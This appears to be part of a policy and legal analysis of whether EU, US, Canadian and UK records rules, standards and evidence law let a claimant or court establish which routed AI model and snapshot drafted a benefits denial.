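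An agency that adapts a general chatbot to decide claims can become a provider itself. The chatbot's original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the agency access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified in advance that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. An agency therefore has reason to read the original provider's terms before it starts building.

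### When the EU rules apply

The logging rules were due to apply to benefits systems from August 2, 2026. Cooley (2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on July 27, six days before that deadline. Lawmakers blamed the compliance burden partly on late technical standards and on delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are:

| System | When the logging rules apply |
|---|---|
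| New system for a use listed in the Act, such as benefits eligibility | December 2, 2027 |
| New system covered by the rules for regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older system whose design changes significantly after the relevant date above | From that change |
| Older system intended for public authorities, with no such change | August 2, 2030 |

The benefits system was already running in June 2026, so its provider and deployer could have until August 2030 to comply. A significant change in its design after December 2, 2027 would make the duties apply sooner. The amended text doesn't settle whether replacing one model snapshot with another counts as such a change. An integrator that didn't record the replacement couldn't show when it happened.

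### The standards meant to fill in the details

Two unfinished standards are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, its European counterpart. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the Act.

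In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft, and prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from July, still listed both as under development. The catalog entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European adoption of the international standard, gives a publication date of June 14, 2027, which would leave less than six months before the first logging duties apply.

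A published standard gains legal effect only once its reference also appears in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has the reference published there if it finds that the standard accurately reflects the law. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to comply.

The international draft would have systems log user requests and their outcomes, software errors, possible attacks, model drift and human interventions. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, each entry would include times, component identifiers, user IDs where privacy permits, and error details such as retries and fallbacks. The draft does not set a fixed format for entries.

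These fields would help with part of the benefits case. If a call to the small model failed and the fallback took over, the log should show it. But the router's choice on June 9 wasn't an error, so the integrator might not log it unless it treated the choice as part of a request's outcome. The integrator could also use "small-model" as the component identifier, which would distinguish the small model from the large one but not the March 3 snapshot from its successor. VDE summarized the late-2025 draft, and the final text may be more specific.

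The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), might address model versions. Its contents list includes a section on events that indicate potential substantial modifications and another on regularly reassessing which events to log. An integrator that followed both could decide to log every change to the model version an alias points to.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which AI standards skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, and comments from the enquiry go into the next version. If the draft logging standard takes this route, its first edition could appear without a requirement for snapshots even if someone points out the omission during the enquiry.

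### The US records law and the logging memorandum

The Federal Records Act of 1950 requires agencies to keep "adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions and essential transactions. One purpose is to protect the rights of "persons directly affected by the agency's activities", which would include someone whose disability claim an agency denied. Agencies may destroy records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, and the retention period depends on the type of record.

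If the benefits office is a federal agency, the denial letter and claim file are clearly federal records, but the status of the trace is less clear. A general schedule lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records, which they use to produce another record, once the final record exists and they have no further business use for the intermediary ones. The office might put the trace in this category, but the category excludes anything needed as evidence of decision-making, and the trace shows that a cost setting determined which model assessed the claim. Scheduling the trace together with the claim file would be safer.

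The Act doesn't specifically require agencies to record which model they used or its version. The National Archives discussed AI and related technologies in a 2020 white paper, but a white paper doesn't require agencies to log additional information. Each agency therefore has to decide whether documentation of an AI-assisted decision is adequate if it doesn't identify the model.

The White House budget office was much more specific in M-21-31, an August 2021 memorandum on logs for investigating cyberattacks. The memorandum told agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search them quickly, and another 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower. Its basic log fields include an accurate time, a device identifier, a session or transaction ID, source and destination network addresses and, where appropriate, the user and the command, but not a model's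 name or version.

Agencies might still preserve a model's name by accident under M-21-31, because the memorandum also covers activity logs from cloud services. An agency that copied Amazon's 90-day history of model requests into storage under the memorandum would keep it for 30 months, but the history still would not include the name of the model that answered.

### The Canadian directive and the UK standard

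Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. A department that uses proprietary software must obtain and safeguard every released version, and must retain the right to access and test those versions for an audit, investigation or court case. These requirements are close to what is needed to replay a decision.

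The rule is easier to follow for software that a supplier delivers than for a hosted model. The integrator could give a department copies of the router, the filter and extraction model 2.1. The small model's developer would probably not hand over its weights, so the department could test that snapshot only until the supplier retired it.

The directive also requires departments to document their systems' decisions and to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes into use. One question in the assessment is whether the audit trail identifies precisely which version of the system was used for each decision. No other rule discussed here comes as close to requiring a version record for each decision. But the system's version may not identify the models inside it. Suppose the integrator labels its whole product "release 7" and calls the small model through an alias. If the alias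 is later pointed to a new snapshot, decisions made before and after the change will all be correctly labeled "release 7", even though they used different snapshots.

A department can also answer "no" and go ahead. The answers are scored, and a department can make up for a missing version record with other safeguards if its total safeguard score is high enough.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) requires central government departments to publish descriptions of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. The requirement is government policy rather than a statute. The template has fields for each model's name and version and for the system's architecture. A good entry for the benefits system would list all its models and explain how the router works, but like an AI SBOM, it would describe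 the service as a whole rather than how it handled any one claim.

Under the UK reference model for AI services, CDDO also wants an ATRS entry in place before any service above the lowest risk tier reaches the public, and the entry updated after every model change. If a supplier changes the model, the service should normally pause until staff have tested it again. A service in the top tier halts until its senior owner signs off.

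If applied to the small model's alias, this rule would have stopped the benefits service after June 15 and created a dated record of the change. The rule works only if someone notices that the alias now points to a different model.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must keep records | What they must record | For how long | Are the version and route named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | A suitable period, at least six months | Neither |
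| Draft ISO/IEC 24970 | Organizations that adopt it | Requests, errors, interventions and other events | Long-term only where law requires it | Component identifiers and fallbacks, but no version in VDE's summary |
| US Federal Records Act | Federal agencies | Adequate documentation of decisions | Set by an approved schedule | Neither |
| US memorandum M-21-31 | Federal agencies | Security events, with times, addresses and users | 30 months for most logs | Neither |
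| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Decisions, and released versions of software | Set by other records rules | System version in the questionnaire, but no route |
| UK's ATRS | Central government departments | A public description of each tool | No period for individual decisions | Model version for each tool, but no route for each decision |

### The denial challenged eight months later

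Suppose the claimant challenges the June 9, 2026 denial on February 9, 2027. The records that should still exist depend heavily on the country.

**European Union.** The Act's logging duties would not yet apply. If the same events happened five years later, with a denial on June 9, 2031 and a challenge on February 9, 2032, the six-month minimum for keeping logs would have ended on December 9, 2031, two months before the challenge. An integrator that routinely deleted logs after six months would by then have no logs for any of June's 1,000 claims.

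The claimant could argue that six months was too short, because the period also has to suit the system's purpose. If people have a year to challenge a benefits decision, a log that is deleted after six months doesn't support traceability very well. The integrator could reply that data protection law discourages keeping medical information longer than necessary. The integrator could satisfy both concerns by deleting the extracted text early and keeping the model names, but investigators would then lose the evidence of the misread word.

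**United States.** Under M-21-31, the June 9 log entries should be kept for thirty months, until December 2028, and would still be in active storage. With only the basic fields, the office would see that the gateway contacted cloud company A at 10:42. Company A runs both the small and the large model, while company B runs the fallback, so the entry would rule out only the fallback. This would raise the office's estimate of the chance that the small model wrote the draft from 70% to about 71% (70/98).

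A saved cloud activity log could be far more useful. If it showed a request for small-latest, the office would know that the router had picked the small model. If the office also knew when that alias had switched to a different snapshot, it could work out from the request's date which snapshot was used.

**Canada.** The result would depend on how the department had answered the version question in its impact assessment. If it had truthfully answered "yes", it could look up the system version for June 9. If that version fixed a dated snapshot for each model, the department would know which snapshots were in use, but it would still need the routing record to know whether the small or the large model had answered.

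In the United Kingdom, the June entry under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) would list the three models that could have written the draft. By February the current entry should name the new snapshot, so the investigator would need an archived copy of the June entry or the model registry.

In all four places, the office could do better by keeping its routing records for as long as a claimant can bring a challenge, plus the time a court might take to decide it. A year of the office's trace records, without the text, would take up only about 48 megabytes.

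### Are general duties enough?

The argument for general duties is that nobody can predict which events will matter. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft says in its introduction that developers can't fully know what to log until a system is running, that relevance changes over time, and that logging has drawbacks. A detailed list can also become outdated. The fields listed in M-21-31 suited investigations of hackers in 2021, but they reveal almost nothing about which model wrote a letter in 2026.

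Supporters of general duties can also point out that the law is meant to work with standards and guidelines. Standards can specify which fields to record, and can be revised faster than a statute. The Omnibus calls for Commission guidelines on applying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12, 25 and 26. A regulator could use these guidelines to explain that traceability normally includes recording the model's version.

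The argument against relying on general duties is that organizations already have them and still fail to keep the right records. Ojewale and colleagues report that after a harmful error, organizations often can't tell which version of a model was live. In their hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs the model version, the prompts and settings, and the rollout controls that determined which customers got which version. In many real deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, so a bank might have plenty of logs and still be unable to answer the customer's complaint.

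A vague duty is also hard to enforce. If two integrators ran identical systems, and one logged the snapshot for every claim while the other logged only errors, both could plausibly say that their logs suited the system's purpose. A regulator would have to show in each case that the logs were inadequate.

A short list of required fields combined with a general duty to keep records seems better than either alone. The list could include the model requested, the model that answered and the router's choice, while the general duty would cover whatever else a particular system needed. EU lawmakers have already written such a list, with four items, for biometric systems. The extra cost would be small for an integrator that already runs a gateway.

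Audit offices have found that agencies struggle even with basic records:

- In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that 17 of 23 major agencies were still at the lowest of M-21-31's four logging levels. Only three had reached the highest, which all of them were supposed to reach by August of that year.
- The same month, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the AI inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies.
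- The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across Dutch central government in 2024, and only 5% of them were in the public algorithm register.
- In the UK, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted in 2025 that departments had published only 33 ATRS records by that January, almost a year after the standard became mandatory.

The evidence from Canada is similar. By 2024, researchers had listed about 300 automated tools in government, but departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Many of those tools probably didn't need one, because they weren't involved in decisions about people.

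These counts measure security logs, inventories and public registers, so they don't show how often an agency could trace a decision to a model. An audit office could measure that by picking 50 AI-assisted decisions at random, some more than six months old, and requiring the agency to identify the model, version and route for each.

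## How can a court or an affected person establish which model was used?

The claimant in the benefits case has a denial letter with a caseworker's name on it and no sign that an AI model was involved. If the letter gives "able to stand" as its reason, the claimant can appeal with the doctor's note and may win without learning how the mistake happened. The model's identity matters more when the stated reason is vague, the office defends its decision, or other people have received similar letters. In those cases, the claimant can ask for an explanation, file a freedom-of-information request, or go to court and demand the office's records.

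### Explanation rights and information requests

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people significantly affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the decision's main elements and of the role a high-risk AI system played in it. They request the explanation from the deployer, here the benefits office. The office could answer that a drafting assistant read the file and proposed a denial, which a caseworker then checked. That would probably satisfy the article, even though the assistant consists of five models and a router. The 2026 amendments postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems, so an office could argue that the right has no practical effect before December 2027.

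The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives someone subject to an automated decision the right to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not.

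The credit agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right of access. National law can't automatically exclude access because a trade secret is involved.

For the benefits claimant, a good explanation of this kind would be that the system denied the claim in 70% of replayed runs with "able to stand" and 25% of those with "unable to stand". The office can't calculate those figures without knowing which model to run. A description of how the large model assesses claims would also be wrong for a claim that the small model handled.

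The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the office could argue that it doesn't apply because a caseworker signed the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, however, the same court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender relied on it heavily. If caseworkers signed 950 of June's 1,000 drafts unchanged, the claimant could similarly argue that the drafts were automated decisions.

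In the United States, the claimant could ask a federal agency for their own file under the Privacy Act and for other records, such as the router's settings in June, under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). But FOIA doesn't require an agency to create a record it never had, and it lets the agency withhold trade secrets, which might include the router's scoring formula. It also expressly covers a contractor's records only if the contractor keeps them for the agency for records management, so it might not cover a log that the integrator keeps to run its own gateway.

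A claimant who asks for "the AI used in my case" will probably get a product name. It would be better to give the claim number and ask for the model named in the reply, the response ID, the prompt revision, and the router's score and threshold. The office would then have to look up each field or admit that it has no record of it.

### How a lawsuit revealed the use of ChatGPT

A dispute over humanities grants shows how much a court can uncover and how long that can take. In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). When a US court reviews a decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency must produce the administrative record, meaning everything its decision-makers directly or indirectly considered. According to a May ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern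 District of New York (2026), the government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI.

The court found this record incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The roughly 3,700 documents added showed that Justin Fox, a member of the DOGE team, had used ChatGPT to look for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in grants that NEH staff had marked "N/A" for such links. American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) puts the number of these grants at 1,162. The NEH's acting chair, whose name appeared on the termination letters, testified that he hadn't known ChatGPT was used.

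The evidence came from depositions and a spreadsheet of the prompts and answers. The court's account of Fox's review quotes the prompt, but neither that account nor the plaintiffs' gives a model version. ChatGPT offered several models in March 2025, so the product name doesn't identify which one classified the grants.

Even the exact prompt is slightly uncertain. Both versions of the prompt limit answers to 120 characters, but the plaintiffs also quote an instruction not to use the phrase "this description". One answer, about a history of the plastics industry, begins "Yes. This description" and runs to almost 180 characters. Either the model failed to follow both instructions or Fox used different wording for that grant. Anyone trying to replay the request would need to know which wording Fox used.

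The court ordered the fuller record on December 18, 2025, more than eight months after the terminations. If the only evidence had been a log of Fox's March prompts, kept for six months, it would have been deleted by the end of September.

### Getting a log into evidence in a US court

A party that has a log must authenticate it by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the party claims. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) allows this through evidence that describes "a process or system" and shows that it produces an accurate result. Used by itself, this rule requires a live witness, according to material from the Colorado Judicial Branch. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person provide a written certification instead, much as a company certifies its business records. Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* describes using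 Rule 902(13) with Rule 901(b)(9).

Parties seem to use Rule 901(b)(9) rarely. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, found only 19 federal opinions discussing authentication under the rule from January 2020 to April 2026. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in just two of them. Testimony from a witness with knowledge was the most common alternative. These were written opinions, so the count misses cases in which nobody objected.

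In one of the 19, a federal court in Mississippi refused to accept data about a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates didn't address the accuracy of the system. The benefits office could face the same problem. The integrator could certify that its gateway correctly copies the model name from each reply, but not that the name was true, because only cloud company A knows which snapshot it served. To prove that small-2026-03-03 wrote the June 9 draft, a party would ideally have a certificate from each company, with the response ID linking the two records.

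These rules govern trials, but some other proceedings, such as Social Security hearings, can admit evidence that a court would exclude. A benefits claimant might therefore need Rule 902(13) only in a later lawsuit.

A separate proposal, Rule 707, concerns AI output used as evidence. Under Rule 702, expert witnesses must show that their methods are reliable, including any AI they relied on. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) explains that this rule doesn't clearly apply when a witness merely "pressed the button" and reports what the machine produced. The first draft of Rule 707 extended the reliability test to such cases. The committee published the draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, many objecting that the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

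On May 7, 2026, the committee declined to recommend the rule and rewrote it. The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence". It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and the party offering the evidence must give notice. LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants' interests, describes an October 2026 symposium on whether any such rule is needed in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules project. As of December 2026, Rule 707 is still a draft, and by the Texas essay's calculation it couldn't take effect before December 2029.

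Rule 707 probably wouldn't apply to the trace, since a gateway's record of a model name isn't a prediction or an opinion. It could apply if a party offered an AI tool's analysis of the trace, or a classifier's output on which model wrote the letter, without an expert. The party would then have to show that the method was reliable for this case, and an accuracy figure measured on last year's models would be weak evidence of that.

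Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would fill the gap differently, by treating AI statements as hearsay, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Hearsay rules generally stop witnesses from repeating what another person told them, though courts could still admit AI statements under exceptions. The proposal is attractive when a police officer repeats a chatbot's conclusion about a suspect. But hearsay rules apply only when someone offers a statement to prove that it is true, so they usually wouldn't apply in a dispute over a denial, where the claimant offers the draft to prove what the system produced.

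### The English presumption and the Post Office convictions

English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 2000, a statute required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. After Parliament repealed the statute, the older common-law presumption applied again.

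The Post Office's Horizon accounting software showed how dangerous it can be for courts to rely on a computer system's output. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon's faulty figures (Mayer Brown (2025)). Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in May 2024, but the statute didn't cover about 100 cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) (Computer Weekly, *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026)). In July 2026, the review of those cases was still being criticised as slow.

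The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) explains that once a party shows the software may not have been working correctly, the other side has to prove that it was. In principle, this makes the presumption easy for a defendant to rebut. But the Post Office and Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, held the records of Horizon's faults. A subpostmaster needed those records to raise a doubt, but had little basis for demanding them until a doubt had been raised.

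The software version also mattered in *Bates v Post Office*, the 2019 civil judgment that established the faults. The judge assessed three versions of Horizon separately and found the original "not remotely robust", its 2010 replacement only slightly better, and the version introduced in 2017 far more robust. The date of a shortfall was normally enough to identify the version a branch had been using, whereas in the benefits system the date would leave three possible models.

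Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the presumption. As far as public records show, the presumption has not changed since. EWI reports that the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. The June 9 trace contains both kinds, because the router generated its score of 0.05 and the gateway recorded the time.

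Reversing the presumption would only partly help with AI. The extraction model that read "unable" as "able" may have been running exactly as designed, so proof that the computer was working would establish very little about whether its output was correct.

### Three cases about secret government tools

American courts had considered opaque algorithms in government well before agencies began using language models. Three cases are especially well known:

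| Case | Tool | Result | What the affected people could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Idaho, 2016) | A formula that set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities | The budget process violated due process, and the state had to repair it | The formula and its data, after the court rejected a claim of trade secrecy |
| *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (Texas, 2017) | Software that scored teachers from their students' test results | The due process claim could go to trial, and the parties later settled | Their scores, but not enough to recalculate them |
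| *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016) | COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend | The sentence stood, but future reports had to carry written warnings | His answers and scores, but not how the company weighted them |

In Idaho, disclosure of the formula was decisive because it allowed the plaintiffs' experts to show that the state had built it on incomplete and unreliable data. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Eric Loomis could check whether the facts entered about him were correct but couldn't test how the software turned them into a high risk score. The Wisconsin court considered this acceptable because the judge hadn't relied on the score alone.

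The Houston court reasoned that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district eventually agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. A benefits claimant could similarly argue that an office that can't establish how its system reached a decision shouldn't use it for such decisions.

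### What changes when the tool is a route

In all three cases, everyone knew which tool had produced the result. The plaintiffs in Idaho could demand "the formula" because there was only one. If a court ordered the benefits integrator to disclose how each of its models works, the claimant might receive thousands of pages and still not know which model was used for the June 9 draft.

Overall error rates also become less informative. Suppose the office finds that the small model wrongly denied 6% of its claims, the large model 2% and the fallback model 10%. Weighted by June's traffic, the average is about 5%. The office could truthfully give a court that figure even though claimants whose files went to the fallback model faced twice that risk.

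Group lawsuits may also be harder to organize. The NEH court applied its preliminary order to the whole proposed class because the government had treated all the grants the same way. The benefits office could argue that June's claimants have too little in common, since four different snapshots drafted their letters. The claimants could reply that their cases all went through the same router and extraction model, and that the office's failure to record the route affected every one of them.

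Routing also creates a new argument about fairness. If the claimant had applied before the manager changed the cost setting, the large model would have assessed the same records. A court might regard this as arbitrary. The office would probably answer that human caseworkers vary too, and that agencies have always assigned files according to workload. That reply is reasonable if the two models are about equally accurate, but the office would need results for each model to prove that they are.

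No reported decision from 2025 or 2026 seems to have depended on which model, or which version, a government used. In the NEH case, the version was unrecorded and nobody needed it. The closest example is *Matter of Weber*, a New York decision from October 2024 that concerned a private witness. An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation of investment losses but couldn't remember his prompt. The judge asked Copilot the same question about an investment's value on three court computers and received answers of $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. He didn't establish whether different models or only chance had caused the variation. He gave the expert's Copilot calculations no weight as reliable evidence and held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it.

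### Who loses when the record is missing?

The answer depends heavily on the type of case. When a court reviews an agency's decision, a gap in the record tends to hurt the agency, because judges can't uphold reasoning they can't see. The NEH court ruled that the original 27 documents didn't permit meaningful review, without first requiring the plaintiffs to prove that anyone had destroyed evidence.

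A claimant suing for money in a US federal court is in a weaker position. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic information was unfavorable to the party that lost it only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. If the loss was careless, the judge can order milder measures to undo the harm. The duty to preserve evidence normally begins when a party should expect a lawsuit. An integrator that deleted its June logs on schedule in December, before any complaint, would probably face no penalty. Neither would one that never logged which model answered, because it had no record to preserve. Some laws separately require agencies to retain records.

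The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more favorable to injured people. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The main steps are:

1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
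3. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the person shows that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, so a denied benefit alone wouldn't qualify. Suppose a public hospital buys a similar system in 2027 to sort referrals, and a misread note delays a patient's treatment. The patient could ask the court to order the supplier to produce the routing record. But the duty covers only evidence at a defendant's disposal, and the supplier might answer that it never kept a record. The patient would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases. Like the GSA clause, the directive gives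 suppliers some incentive to log less, though the fourth step reduces it.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have created similar disclosure duties and presumptions for fault-based claims, which could have covered other kinds of loss. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Is the agency answerable whichever model ran?

There is a good argument that claimants shouldn't have to establish which model was used. The office chose the system, wrote the instructions and issued the letter in its own name. A claimant has no contract with the integrator or its suppliers and can't inspect their machines. If the office could defend itself by blaming a model, each added supplier would make the office harder to hold accountable.

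The NEH ruling supports this view. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected* reports that Judge Colleen McMahon found "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT", which she called the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. The same reasoning would cover a system with five models, because the office would have chosen all of them, or chosen the contractor that did. It would also have applied if Fox had used a different version of ChatGPT.

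This settles who is accountable to the claimant. The office still needs attribution to correct decisions about other people, because a ruling for one claimant doesn't identify everyone else whose claims the same faulty snapshot processed. A judge would need a list of those claims to order the office to reopen them.

Making only the agency answerable can also put pressure on the wrong person inside it. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes a therapist who supervises several chatbots and takes the blame for their failures without much power to prevent them. The caseworker who signed the June 9 letter is in a similar position. Percy and d'Avila Garcez want each company in the supply chain to be accountable for its own contribution, which requires evidence of what each company contributed to a particular result.

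The need is clearest when the office tries to recover its costs. In an ordinary civil claim, it must show that its case is more likely than not to be true. Its replay result would help show that the extraction error caused the June 9 denial, since the measured rates imply at least a 64% chance that it did. That estimate uses the claimant's own file, but it could be disputed because the number of runs was small.

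Traffic totals are a much weaker basis for a claim. Suppose the office has compensated someone with a back injury for a wrong denial on June 20 and wants the small model's supplier to repay it. The gateway's trace is missing, but the small model handled 70% of claims that month. Courts have long been reluctant to decide cases on such figures, even when they seem high enough. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver in Massachusetts had swerved to avoid a bus and hit a parked car, on a street where the defendant had the only bus franchise. The state's highest court held that mathematical chances in the driver's favor weren't sufficient without evidence about the actual bus.

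California's supreme court made an exception in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) for women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug decades earlier and who couldn't identify the manufacturer. It allowed them to recover damages from each company in proportion to its share of the market, unless the company could prove that it hadn't made the drug their mothers took. Applied to the June 20 denial, this rule would divide the damages 70%, 28% and 2% among the suppliers of the small, large and fallback models. But the drug companies had all sold essentially the same product, while the models have different faults, so the large model's supplier could have to pay 28% of the damages for an error that its model doesn't make.
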